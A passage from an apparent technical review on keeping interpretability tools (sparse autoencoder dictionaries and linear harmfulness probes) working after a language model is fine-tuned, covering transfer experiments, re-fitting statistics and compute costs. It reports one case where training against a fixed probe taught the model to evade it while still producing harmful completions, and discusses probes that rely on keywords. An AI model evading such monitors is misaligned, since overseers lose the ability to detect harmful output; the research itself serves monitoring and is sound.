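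Before the fine-tuning step, the researchers ran a small test on chat data. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer them. They then tested the base dictionary and the from-scratch chat dictionary on the prompts and the answers separately, again leaving out the extreme tokens. Both dictionaries reconstructed this text worse than they had reconstructed the Pile, and the base dictionary stayed close to the chat dictionary, especially on loss. But neither dictionary had been trained on conversations, so this closeness shows only that the change of text affected both about equally. It doesn't show how much better a dictionary trained on such text would do. The loss on the prompts is also hard to interpret, since instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict the user's words.

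Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison for the first Gemma Scope. They trained dictionaries from scratch on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with between 4 and 8 billion tokens each. They used web documents from ordinary pre-training data, wrapping each one in Gemma's markers for a user's question and a model's response to imitate the format of a chat. They then tested both the base and chat dictionaries on 1,024 responses that the chat model had generated to prompts from instruction-tuning data. The base dictionaries raised the next-token loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but compared less favourably on FVU.

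Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the two measures disagree because chat training may mostly reweight old features and add a few new, chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. Missing these new features would raise the FVU but barely affect the loss. Galichin and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning mainly recombines existing concepts. If Lieberum and colleagues are right about the new features, next-token loss is a poor measure of whether a dictionary has captured what is distinctive about a chat model, even on real conversations.

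*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's second collection of dictionaries, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained dictionaries on the pre-trained models, then fine-tuned a copy of each for the instruction-tuned version, changing both the model and the data. They took user prompts from two public collections of conversations, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had the corresponding Gemma model answer them, and trained on the resulting activations. They say that starting from the pre-trained dictionaries sped up convergence, made sparsity easier to control, and produced dictionaries that users can compare directly with the originals.

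This is much closer to what someone monitoring a chat model would want. McDougall and colleagues also write that moving from the pre-trained to the instruction-tuned model preserves the interpretability of the latents, but the Mistral experiment they cite for this didn't test interpretability. Their own interpretability scores, grouped by firing frequency, come from dictionaries for the pre-trained 1B model, so they don't test the claim either. However, they do provide the pairs of dictionaries needed to check it.

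How the training text is packed may also matter. Standard training code packs unrelated documents into blocks of fixed length, so tokens from one document can attend to another. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that this adds harmful noise to the gradients when the dictionary is for an instruction-tuned model. Their alternative matches the training data to what such a model normally reads. They report a reconstruction error of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.20 for the baseline. This suggests that packing conversations into ordinary blocks could lose some of the benefit of collecting them.

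*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) skipped adaptation. It trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base model of GPT-4o, using pre-training documents, and then applied it unchanged to chat conversations with post-trained versions of the model. Both the weights and the text therefore differed from those used to train the dictionary. Skipping adaptation avoids the question of how fine-tuning the dictionary changes its latents, but anything the new models represent in a direction missing from the base dictionary will end up in the reconstruction error.

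### Adding the model's predictions to the loss

The Mistral recipe trains the dictionary to minimise the squared error between activations and their reconstructions. An error of length 1 adds the same amount to this loss whether the later layers depend heavily on its direction or ignore it. Training can also penalise the error's effect on the model's output. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities when it runs intact and when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

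Training on this from the start is expensive, because every step has to run the rest of the model forwards and backwards. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried adding it only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this final stage is

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

where Karvonen recomputes α for every batch. The raw squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times the KL term, depending on the model and layer, so a fixed weight would need tuning each time. With this α, the two terms are always equal and the loss has the same value as the squared error alone, which keeps an existing sparsity penalty in proportion. The KL term still has an influence as long as the code treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. McDougall and colleagues do this in their version of the loss, which adds a setting for the relative weight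 of the two terms. They applied it to a selected few of their dictionaries.

Karvonen's main comparison used dictionaries with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. One set trained on squared error for 475 million tokens and on the combined loss for the last 25 million, while another used the combined loss for all 500 million. Overall, the short finetune cut the added next-token loss by 20–50%. How it compared with the full version depended on k, the number of latents that fire per token:

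- With k at 40, 80 or 160, the short finetune matched or beat training on the combined loss throughout, in about half the time.
- With k at 20, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. Karvonen suggests that very sparse dictionaries may need more tokens or a different learning rate.
- With k at 160, squared error alone already did about as well as the combined loss throughout, though the short finetune still brought some improvement.

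An alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and adapt the language model to it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add small trainable matrices to the model's frozen weights. In Karvonen's tests, adapters across all layers did slightly worse than fine-tuning the dictionary, and adapters only in the layers after the dictionary did much worse. Adapters in the earlier layers are also a problem for most dictionaries other than TopK ones, because training can lower the loss by changing the activations in ways that evade the sparsity penalty.

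Adapting the model has a more basic problem for someone who wants to interpret a newly updated model, because adapters would replace that model with a slightly different one that suits the old dictionary.

Other light repairs captured much of the finetune's gain. A small linear layer or a small network after the dictionary achieved roughly 60% of it, and a rank-2 adapter on the dictionary's own weights achieved more than half. Adding the small layer or network to an already finetuned dictionary brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that dictionaries trained on squared error share a simple error that many methods can correct, which fits with how little data the finetune needs. The finetune is limited evidence about model updates, though, because Karvonen used the same language model before and after, so it corrected a flaw in how the dictionary had learned to represent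 that model's activations. A dictionary moved to a chat model has this flaw too, plus any mismatch caused by the update, and that mismatch may not be so simple.

Lower loss did not reliably make the latents more useful, either. Karvonen also fine-tuned published dictionaries on 15 million tokens and scored them on *SAEBench*. ReLU dictionaries got better at representing a known concept with a single latent and at changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK dictionaries showed smaller and less consistent changes.

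Fine-tuning also changed the latents. In three of the four dictionaries that Karvonen checked, decoder directions rotated more than encoder rows. This is mildly encouraging for reusing existing labels, because labels mostly describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. In the fourth, the smaller ReLU dictionary, the encoder changed more.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the new chat-specific features hardly affect the next token. If they are right, I expect the KL term to have a further drawback for chat models. It gives extra weight to whatever affects the next token, so finetuning with this loss might improve the metrics while giving less weight to the features that set the chat model apart. None of these experiments tested this, but comparing the two losses on the same chat dictionaries would test it fairly directly.

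### Where the old dictionary is a poor start

The figure of 5 million tokens comes from an easy case, because the Mistral dictionary already worked on more than 99% of tokens before fine-tuning. Gemma v1 2B would have been a harder test, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a dictionary for it.

In a follow-up course project, another team applied existing base-model dictionaries, without adapting them, to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics (MetaMath) and a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code. They used 256,000 tokens of each dictionary's training text and excluded extreme activations when measuring FVU and loss.

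| Model | L0 | FVU | Added loss | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 54 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 85 | 11.27 | 4.21 | 0.1% |

The results on the mathematics model resemble those on Mistral's chat model, with a higher FVU and almost no change in added loss. On the Python model, the dictionary's squared error is about eleven times what one would get by always predicting the average activation. But the Python model was trained from Gemma's chat version, so it is two rounds of training away from the base model, and the earlier experiment found that the dictionary already failed after the first round. The results therefore don't show that learning to program disrupts a dictionary more than learning mathematics does.

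The team also ran the same text through both models in each pair and correlated each latent's values, using a sample of about 1,000 ordinary latents per pair. The average correlation was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.39 for the Gemma pair. About a tenth of the latents in the Gemma pair had a correlation above 0.8, though the team warns that this could be noise. Nearly half of the Gemma dictionary's latents did not fire on the base model. Almost all of these fired on the Python model, but only weakly in the sample the team examined. Because they now fire, a finetune could put them to use, but they would need new descriptions.

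Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations beforehand, which takes little compute, might have predicted the difference. Their average cosine similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two pairs of models can't establish a threshold, and the team calls the relationship anecdotal. The distilled models that Tsatsos measured fall between these two values, where the two cases give little guidance.

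Some of the clearest measurements of a dictionary breaking down come from image models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK dictionary on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. They then fine-tuned the encoder in several ways to classify images and applied the original dictionary to each fine-tuned version. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA is 1 when the arrangements are identical, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change it.

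| Image encoder | CKA with the original | FVU | Share of features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| fine-tuned weights averaged with the original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After standard fine-tuning, the dictionary does worse than a constant guess and no longer finds four-fifths of the features it found before on the same images. CKA dropped to 0.40, which means that the relations between images have changed. If the activations had only rotated, CKA would have stayed at 1, and rotating the dictionary in the same way would have repaired it. A warm start would have much more to relearn than a rotation. Morelli and colleagues didn't try to fine-tune the dictionary, so we don't know how many tokens or images that would take.

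The last row matters even when a dictionary seems fine. The penalty kept the activations so close to the original that the FVU rose by only 0.01, but a third of the features still changed.

A fixed dictionary is useful for detecting this kind of change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an unmodified Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four different tasks, on the grounds that any change in the latents must come from the model rather than from adapting the dictionary. That reasoning holds only while the dictionary still reconstructs the activations reasonably well. With an FVU of 11, or even 1.28, a change in which latents fire may reflect the dictionary's failure more than what the model has learned.

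Morelli and colleagues propose preventing the mismatch while the model is being fine-tuned. Their method keeps the dictionary frozen and adds two penalties to the model's training loss. The first applies when an activation changes in a way that the dictionary's latents can't represent, and the second when a latent fires on an image where it was silent before. Because a TopK dictionary always has k active latents, the second penalty pushes the model to keep using the same latents and change only their strengths. The resulting classifiers matched or exceeded the best existing methods on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet and on altered versions of it. Only someone training the model can use this method, and they need a good dictionary before they start. The method also restricts what the model can learn, which may be harder to accept for a chat model than for an image classifier.

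## Re-fitting a probe with few labels

A linear probe is far smaller than a dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 weights and one offset, about the size of a single latent's encoder row, and fitting it takes little compute once the activations are available. Labeling the training data takes the most work, because someone has to decide whether each example is harmful, false, or whatever else the probe should detect.

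Old labels can remain valid after a model update. "How can I kill a person?" is an unsafe prompt whichever model receives it. Anyone who still has the labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and fit a new probe to the new activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this after every step of fine-tuning, using the same 1,500 labelled completions each time. Methods that need few labels are useful mainly when new labels are unavoidable, because the old texts are lost or confidential, the monitored text has changed, or the label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer is correct.

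### Five repairs, starting with the cheapest

Keeping the old probe requires labels only to check whether it still works. It is the right choice if the update has hardly moved activations along the probe's weight vector, since perpendicular movement doesn't affect the score.

The next simplest repair is to move the threshold. The probe still computes s = w_old·x + b, but flags a text when s exceeds a new threshold t. This works when the update raises or lowers all scores together. If every score rises by 3, as in the earlier example, moving the threshold from 0 to 3 restores the correct decisions. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks texts, so the AUC stays at its post-update value.

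Someone can set the threshold t using only harmless prompts, which are usually easy to collect, by deciding what share of them the probe may flag. With 100 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, t would be the fifth-highest score, though the true false-positive rate would lie between about 2% and 10% in 95% of such samples. This method also doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses. Someone can even adjust t without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and adding the average change in score to the old threshold. But this is only correct if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts have moved by about the same amount.

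Re-fitting the offset and scale changes two numbers, a and c, which turn the old score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

Fitting a and c requires labels from both classes, though a few dozen are probably enough because there are only two numbers to fit. This corrects probabilities that have become too extreme or too cautious, which matters if another system uses them as probabilities. For deciding whether to flag an example, a new threshold would work just as well, because when a is positive, a·s + c is above zero exactly when s is above −c/a. If the fitted a is clearly negative, the old probe now ranks the examples backwards and needs more than recalibration.

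A rotation of the direction that separates the two classes requires new weights. With few labels, it makes sense to penalise distance from the old ones. Write y = +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and let x be its activation in the updated model. The fit then minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·x_i + b))) + λ‖w − w_old‖²

The first term is the usual logistic loss, and λ sets how strongly the old weights hold. With a very large λ only the offset b can move, so the result is again just a new threshold. At the minimum the gradient with respect to w is zero, which gives

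w = w_old + (1/2λ) Σ y_i q_i x_i

Here q_i is the probability that the re-fitted probe assigns to the wrong class for example i. The correction is therefore a weighted sum of the labelled activations, and examples that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing. With 100 labels and 4,096 entries per activation, the correction can change w in at most 100 independent directions. The old weights remain in the other 3,996. Ordinary regularised logistic regression penalises ‖w‖² instead, which sets the weights in those directions to zero and discards what the original, larger training set contributed to them.

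The penalty only makes sense if w and w_old use the same units. Tsatsos, for example, first standardises each entry of the activation by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. The penalised fit would have to apply the same averages and standard deviations to the updated model's activations, or convert the old weights. The fit also needs a value for λ, and choosing one by cross-validation means holding out some of the few labels in each fold.

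Re-fitting from scratch drops w_old and is the obvious choice when the old probe is close to chance or ranks examples backwards. The successors' own probes in Tsatsos's experiments used up to 450 labelled prompts, a rough guide to the usual scale. With very few labels, the choice of fitting method may not matter much. In a comparison without any model update, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that a regularised logistic probe matched or beat a closed-form alternative at every training size from 2 to 200 examples.

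Re-fitting a linear probe can't recover a property that the updated model no longer represents linearly at the chosen layer. The remaining options are to probe another layer or another position in the text, or to use a different kind of classifier.

### Unchanged probes on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos provides the most direct evidence on keeping the old probe. He used four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two successors of each, a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's chat model. He divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing unsafe prompts and the safe prompts that share their alarming words. He trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so it could not have memorised the words in the test prompts.

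He then applied each base model's probe and its standardisation, unchanged, to the successors. For comparison, he trained a new probe on each successor with the same prompts. He also measured how far the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one, had rotated.

| Base model and successor | Rotation | AUC on base | AUC of old probe on successor | AUC of new probe on successor |
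|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
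| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The test groups were small, and the confidence intervals for the change are as wide as ±0.042, so the results don't rule out a loss of a few hundredths in some models. Tsatsos therefore claims similar observed accuracy but not equivalence.

The last two columns show how much a full re-fit helped. With 375 to 400 training prompts, a new probe beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033. That is a small gain for a complete set of labels, and with only 50 labels, a probe trained from scratch might well be worse than the old one.

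Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusal, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that the benchmark's moderation judged toxic. AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across the eight successors. A new probe trained on XSTest scored about 0.06 higher than the old one on two of the chat models, but it scored lower on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.735 compared with 0.763), so a probe fitted to the new model can still do worse if its training text is a poor match for the test prompts.

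The threshold transferred much worse than the ranking. On OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, false alarms rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones, while AUC hardly fell. Scores for the benign prompts must have risen relative to the threshold, and scores for the toxic prompts presumably rose too, since otherwise AUC would have fallen more.

Moving the threshold is the natural repair here, but the new threshold has to be set on text like the text the probe will monitor. Tsatsos also set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On the same models, those thresholds caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A threshold re-tuned on XSTest after a model update could therefore still be badly wrong for the text the probe monitors in use.

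In two other experiments, probe scores shifted but the classes stayed separable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further fine-tuning of six chat models, the old probes had AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but the old thresholds classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 cases. Resetting the threshold with benign prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97% across four of the models, so this method can't be relied on without a check.

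*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned a model with a reward for low probe scores. When the probe stayed fixed, the scores of harmful and benign completions both fell below its decision boundary, so it stopped flagging harmful completions while the model kept producing them. Scores rose in Tsatsos's distilled models, so one can't apply a standard correction in advance. A probe used as a training target also needs new evidence before anyone trusts it as a monitor, because the training directly rewarded the model for evading it.

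### Why a large rotation can cost little

A rotation of 30° sounds serious, but a simple model suggests that it should do limited damage. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread σ. Let d′ be the distance between their averages, measured in units of σ. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has an average of d′σ and a spread of √2·σ. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

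AUC = Φ(d′/√2), or equivalently d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal size in activation space, and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's weight vector. The distance between the centres along that vector is multiplied by cos θ, while the spread stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the original separation relative to the spread.

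An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A 30° rotation multiplies this separation by cos 30° = 0.87, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and an AUC of about 0.90. The cosine changes slowly at small angles, so a 17° rotation would leave 96% of the separation. A 60° rotation would remove half of it and lower the AUC from 0.93 to 0.77.

The distilled Llama model is close to this example. Its new probe has an AUC of 0.930 and the probe direction rotated by 35.1°, so the old probe should score about 0.886. It scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that the new probes achieved, more than the 82–86% predicted from the cosines.

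Tsatsos favours the explanation that real activations don't form round clouds, so part of the rotation may go into directions that barely affect the old probe's score. The comparison may also slightly overstate the old probe's relative performance, because the new probe is estimated from about 400 prompts and probably falls short of the best possible one. The advantage wasn't consistent on the chat models, where results ranged from 7 percentage points below the prediction to 8 above it. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, which seems right given that only four model families were tested.

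The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it is longer than the median, and which half of the eight prompt groups it belongs to. Distillation rotated these directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction. A measured rotation of 30° therefore shows that the model has changed, but it isn't much use as a warning about a particular probe.

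Larger rotations do occur. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fine-tuning repeatedly re-fitted the probe to the changing model, and the probe's weights ended up as much as 90° from where they started. Under the round-cloud model, a 90° rotation would make the original probe useless. But Tsatsos points out that two regularised probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree, so the angle between weights may exaggerate the change. Even in this rather extreme case, fitting new weights was enough to detect harmfulness about as well as on the original models. After training against a linear probe, newly fitted probes had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

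That work also compared continuing from the probe's previous weights with starting from scratch after every update. The two approaches worked similarly as training signals, except that some later layers became harder to monitor when the probe started from scratch. With 1,500 labelled examples, the old weights may add little. We can't tell from this comparison whether they would help with 50.

### The position in the text matters

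Tsatsos's probes average the last eight tokens of a raw prompt, without chat formatting. Many other probes use a single position at the end of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that these single-position probes can transfer much less well.

He showed German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. At every layer, he trained a probe on one version of each model and tested it on the other, in both directions. One set of probes used activations averaged over the text's tokens. Another used activations at the last position of the prompt, after the question, where the model forms its answer.

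At the text tokens, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the answer position, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a probe that started at an AUC of 0.93, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUC to about 0.91, a loss of 0.7 would lower it to 0.84, and a loss of 1.9 would leave it close to chance.

Many of the text-token probes separated the two classes almost perfectly both before and after post-training, which could hide a moderate loss. The short chat messages are a better test because they were harder, and the largest loss on them for any model was 0.16. The good result at the text tokens therefore doesn't seem to come only from easy data.

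Laubrock standardised each version's activations with that version's own means and standard deviations before testing a probe. This removes any shift common to all texts, so the losses he measured concern the probe's direction. Anyone whose probe standardises its input can make the same correction without labels, by recomputing these statistics on unlabelled text. A probe that kept the old statistics, as Tsatsos's did, could have threshold problems in addition to the losses Laubrock measured.

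Re-fitting would recover some of the loss at the answer position, but not necessarily all of it. In four of the six model families, probes trained and tested on the post-trained version did worse there than probes trained and tested on the base version, for at least one kind of text. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. More labels would not help a linear probe at that position recover information that is no longer linearly available.

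If a probe detects a property of the input text, it seems safer to put it on the text tokens than on the final position. But a probe that predicts whether the model is about to refuse, or whether it believes its own answer, may have to use the positions where that decision or belief forms, and its owner should expect to re-fit it more often.

In Laubrock's experiments, changing the kind of text harmed probes more than post-training did at the text tokens. Probes trained on newspaper articles and applied to chat messages within the same model tended to score human-written messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5 for the two Gemma models. Re-fitting with a few labels from the wrong kind of text could therefore make a working probe worse than chance.

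### Keywords survive an update

A probe might transfer well to updated weights because it mostly detects words such as "bomb" and "kill". The update doesn't change the words in a prompt, so the probe can keep working through a large change in the model, as long as the model still represents those words in roughly the same way. A stable AUC is then no evidence that the probe still detects harmfulness, because it may never have done so.

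Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this problem in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases also mostly scored above 95%. The activation classifiers detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two collections from other sources.

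Part of that last, severe loss of accuracy may come from the threshold. Each of those collections contains only harmful requests, so accuracy is the share of requests that score above the threshold. A probe that still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but gave both lower scores on the new text, could have equally low accuracy. Moving the threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

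Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged at least 63% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the language model then rephrased these requests in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned much about how people phrase the requests in these datasets. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests they also relied on alarming words.

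This is why Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers that see only the text. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the best text-only classifier used short sequences of characters and reached an AUC of 0.728. The probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931, which is 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so they clearly used information in the activations that the text-only classifiers could not extract.

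On OR-Bench the same text-only classifier reached 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped. So when the Llama probe's AUC on OR-Bench persists after distillation, that is only weak evidence that the distilled model still represents harmfulness in the same way, and the XSTest result is more informative.

A text-only classifier can outperform a probe. For Laubrock's short chat messages, a classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes at the answer position. Where a text-only classifier does this well, it may be the better monitor for an input property, since updating the language model can't affect it.

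This affects which examples to label when only 50 or 100 can be labeled. Pairing bomb-making requests with requests for holiday tips will produce a high AUC on almost any model, but the probe will depend heavily on vocabulary. Pairs that share their words but differ in what they ask for are harder to write, but each one constrains the probe more usefully. Easy negatives can greatly inflate scores. In Tsatsos's data, every base-model probe scored at least 0.944 when ordinary Alpaca instructions replaced the benign but alarming prompts.

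### Enough labels to re-fit, too few to notice

A small set of labels can produce a usable probe and still be too small to show whether the old one has deteriorated. The figures below are a worked example rather than the result of an experiment. Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC of A, with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

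where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 50 positives, 50 negatives and an AUC of 0.93, the standard error is about 0.027, which makes the 95% interval roughly 0.88 to 0.98. The drop from 0.93 to 0.90 that the simple model predicts for a 30° rotation is only slightly larger than one standard error.

The comparison is even less precise if the old and new AUCs come from different prompts, because then both are uncertain. The standard error of their difference would be about 0.042. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.03 at the 5% significance level would require roughly 770 examples of each class for each version of the model.

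Using the same prompts on both versions makes the difference in AUC much less noisy. A prompt that is hard for the probe on the old model is usually hard on the new one, so the errors in the two AUCs largely cancel. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.019, and about 160 examples of each class would be enough. The correlation depends on how similar the two models are, so 160 is only a guide.

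Tsatsos's results show a similar gain from pairing. On OR-Bench, the 95% interval for the Qwen2.5-14B probe's AUC on the base model is about ±0.024. The interval for the change in AUC on the distilled model is only ±0.011, whereas with separate prompts it would have been about ±0.034. Even with pairing and almost 2,000 prompts, the interval around the measured change of +0.011 just about reached zero.

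Changes in the threshold are often easier to detect than a slight loss of ranking. Suppose the share of harmless prompts that a probe flags rises from 35% to 55%, which is within the range Tsatsos saw. With 100 harmless prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points even without pairing, so a 20-point rise would usually be detectable. A small set of labels is therefore more useful for finding and fixing a bad threshold than for measuring a slight loss of ranking.

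A probe and its threshold tend to look better on the examples used to fit or set them, so a fair test needs other examples. Someone with 100 labels can hold some back or rotate them through cross-validation, but either way the fit, the threshold and the test all have to share the same small sample. Checking a whole set of adapted tools involves more than this calculation, but the shortage of labels affects every such check.

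### What is known about re-fitting across versions

No published study seems to re-fit a probe with a small, varying number of labels after a model update and compare the result with the old probe. The closest experiments each leave out part of the problem.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes on general-knowledge questions to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations, then tests them on a different set of questions. Fine-tuning the probes on about 20 of the new questions made a negligible difference to accuracy compared with applying them directly. This result may not carry over to a simple linear probe on an updated model, because the paper changed only the questions and its probes also learn which tokens to weight, since ordinary linear probes performed near chance on this task.

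*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of labels. Five vision-language models answered questions about scans and other medical images, and probes trained on ordinary photographs estimated whether each answer was correct. The paper compares using all the labelled medical questions to set the existing probe's threshold with using half to train a new probe and half to set its threshold. The paper measures success by the share of answers that a hospital could accept with a statistical guarantee that at most 20% were wrong.

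With 1,000 labelled questions and results pooled over the five models, a new probe raised the share of answers allowed through from 6.8% to 37.6%. But for one model with 500 labels, setting the old probe's threshold did much better, allowing 48.7% of answers through compared with 5.1% for a new probe. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that setting the threshold tends to work better when labels are few and the old probe is already strong. Their study varied the kind of image, not the model, but the reasoning should also apply to model updates. Since Tsatsos's old probes ranked prompts nearly as well as new ones, I expect the first few dozen labels to be more useful for setting a threshold than for changing the probe's weights.

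A probe may also transfer to an updated model with no re-fitting. The affine maps between models that Chen and colleagues used for dictionaries work for probes too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activations in coordinates based on anchors that the models share. In tests on trivia questions, transferred probes scored at most 0.015 AUC below probes trained on the target model. The gap was 0.038 for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct. Transfer tended to work less well to models that answered fewer questions correctly, so it may be least reliable when an update has made the model worse at the task.

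The missing experiment would take few resources. It could use Tsatsos's base models and successors to compare the old probe, a new threshold, a penalised re-fit and a new probe at 10, 30, 100 and 300 labels, all on the same held-out prompts. His figures suggest that gains on XSTest would be small, because a new probe trained on about 400 prompts improved AUC by at most 0.033. A penalised re-fit could conceivably do better by combining the old training set with the new labels. There would be more to gain at the answer position, where Laubrock found much larger losses, and a few labels might make a visible difference there.

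## What the shortcuts save in compute and labelling

Replacing an interpretability tool after a model update can cost money in four places. For a dictionary, someone has to run the model to collect activations, train on them, and name the latents. For a probe, someone has to collect training labels. A shortcut can cut one of these costs a hundredfold and hardly change the total, so it helps to price them separately. For a dictionary with M latents trained on N tokens,

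cost = N × (running the model + updating the dictionary) + M × t × p

where t is the number of tokens that an explaining model reads per latent and p is the price per token. A probe is so small that its cost is roughly the number of new training labels times the price of each.

### The Mistral dictionary, worked through

The following figures for the Mistral-7B dictionary are estimates, not measurements. They combine its published settings with round assumptions about hardware.

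Each of the sparse autoencoder's roughly 131,000 latents has an encoder row and a decoder column, each with 4,096 entries, for a total of about 1.07 billion parameters. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token, or 6.4 billion FLOPs per token. Collecting an activation at layer 16 of 32 adds 7 billion, because it runs half of the model's 7 billion parameters at two FLOPs each. The total is about 13 billion FLOPs per token.

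Suppose a rented GPU sustains 125 trillion FLOPs per second, 40% of the peak for an Nvidia A100, and costs $2 an hour.

| | From scratch | Fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 million | 5 million | 160 |
| FLOPs | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 160 |
| Optimiser steps | 195,000 | 19,500 | 10 |
| GPU time | 25 hours | 14 minutes | about 110 |
| GPU rental | $50 | $0.50 | about 110 |
| Disk space for activations | 13 TB | 82 GB | 160 |

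The saving in time is smaller than the saving in tokens because the fine-tune used small batches. Every step has to read and rewrite all the parameters and Adam's running averages, however small the batch. That takes perhaps 15 milliseconds, about half as long as the calculations for a batch of 256.

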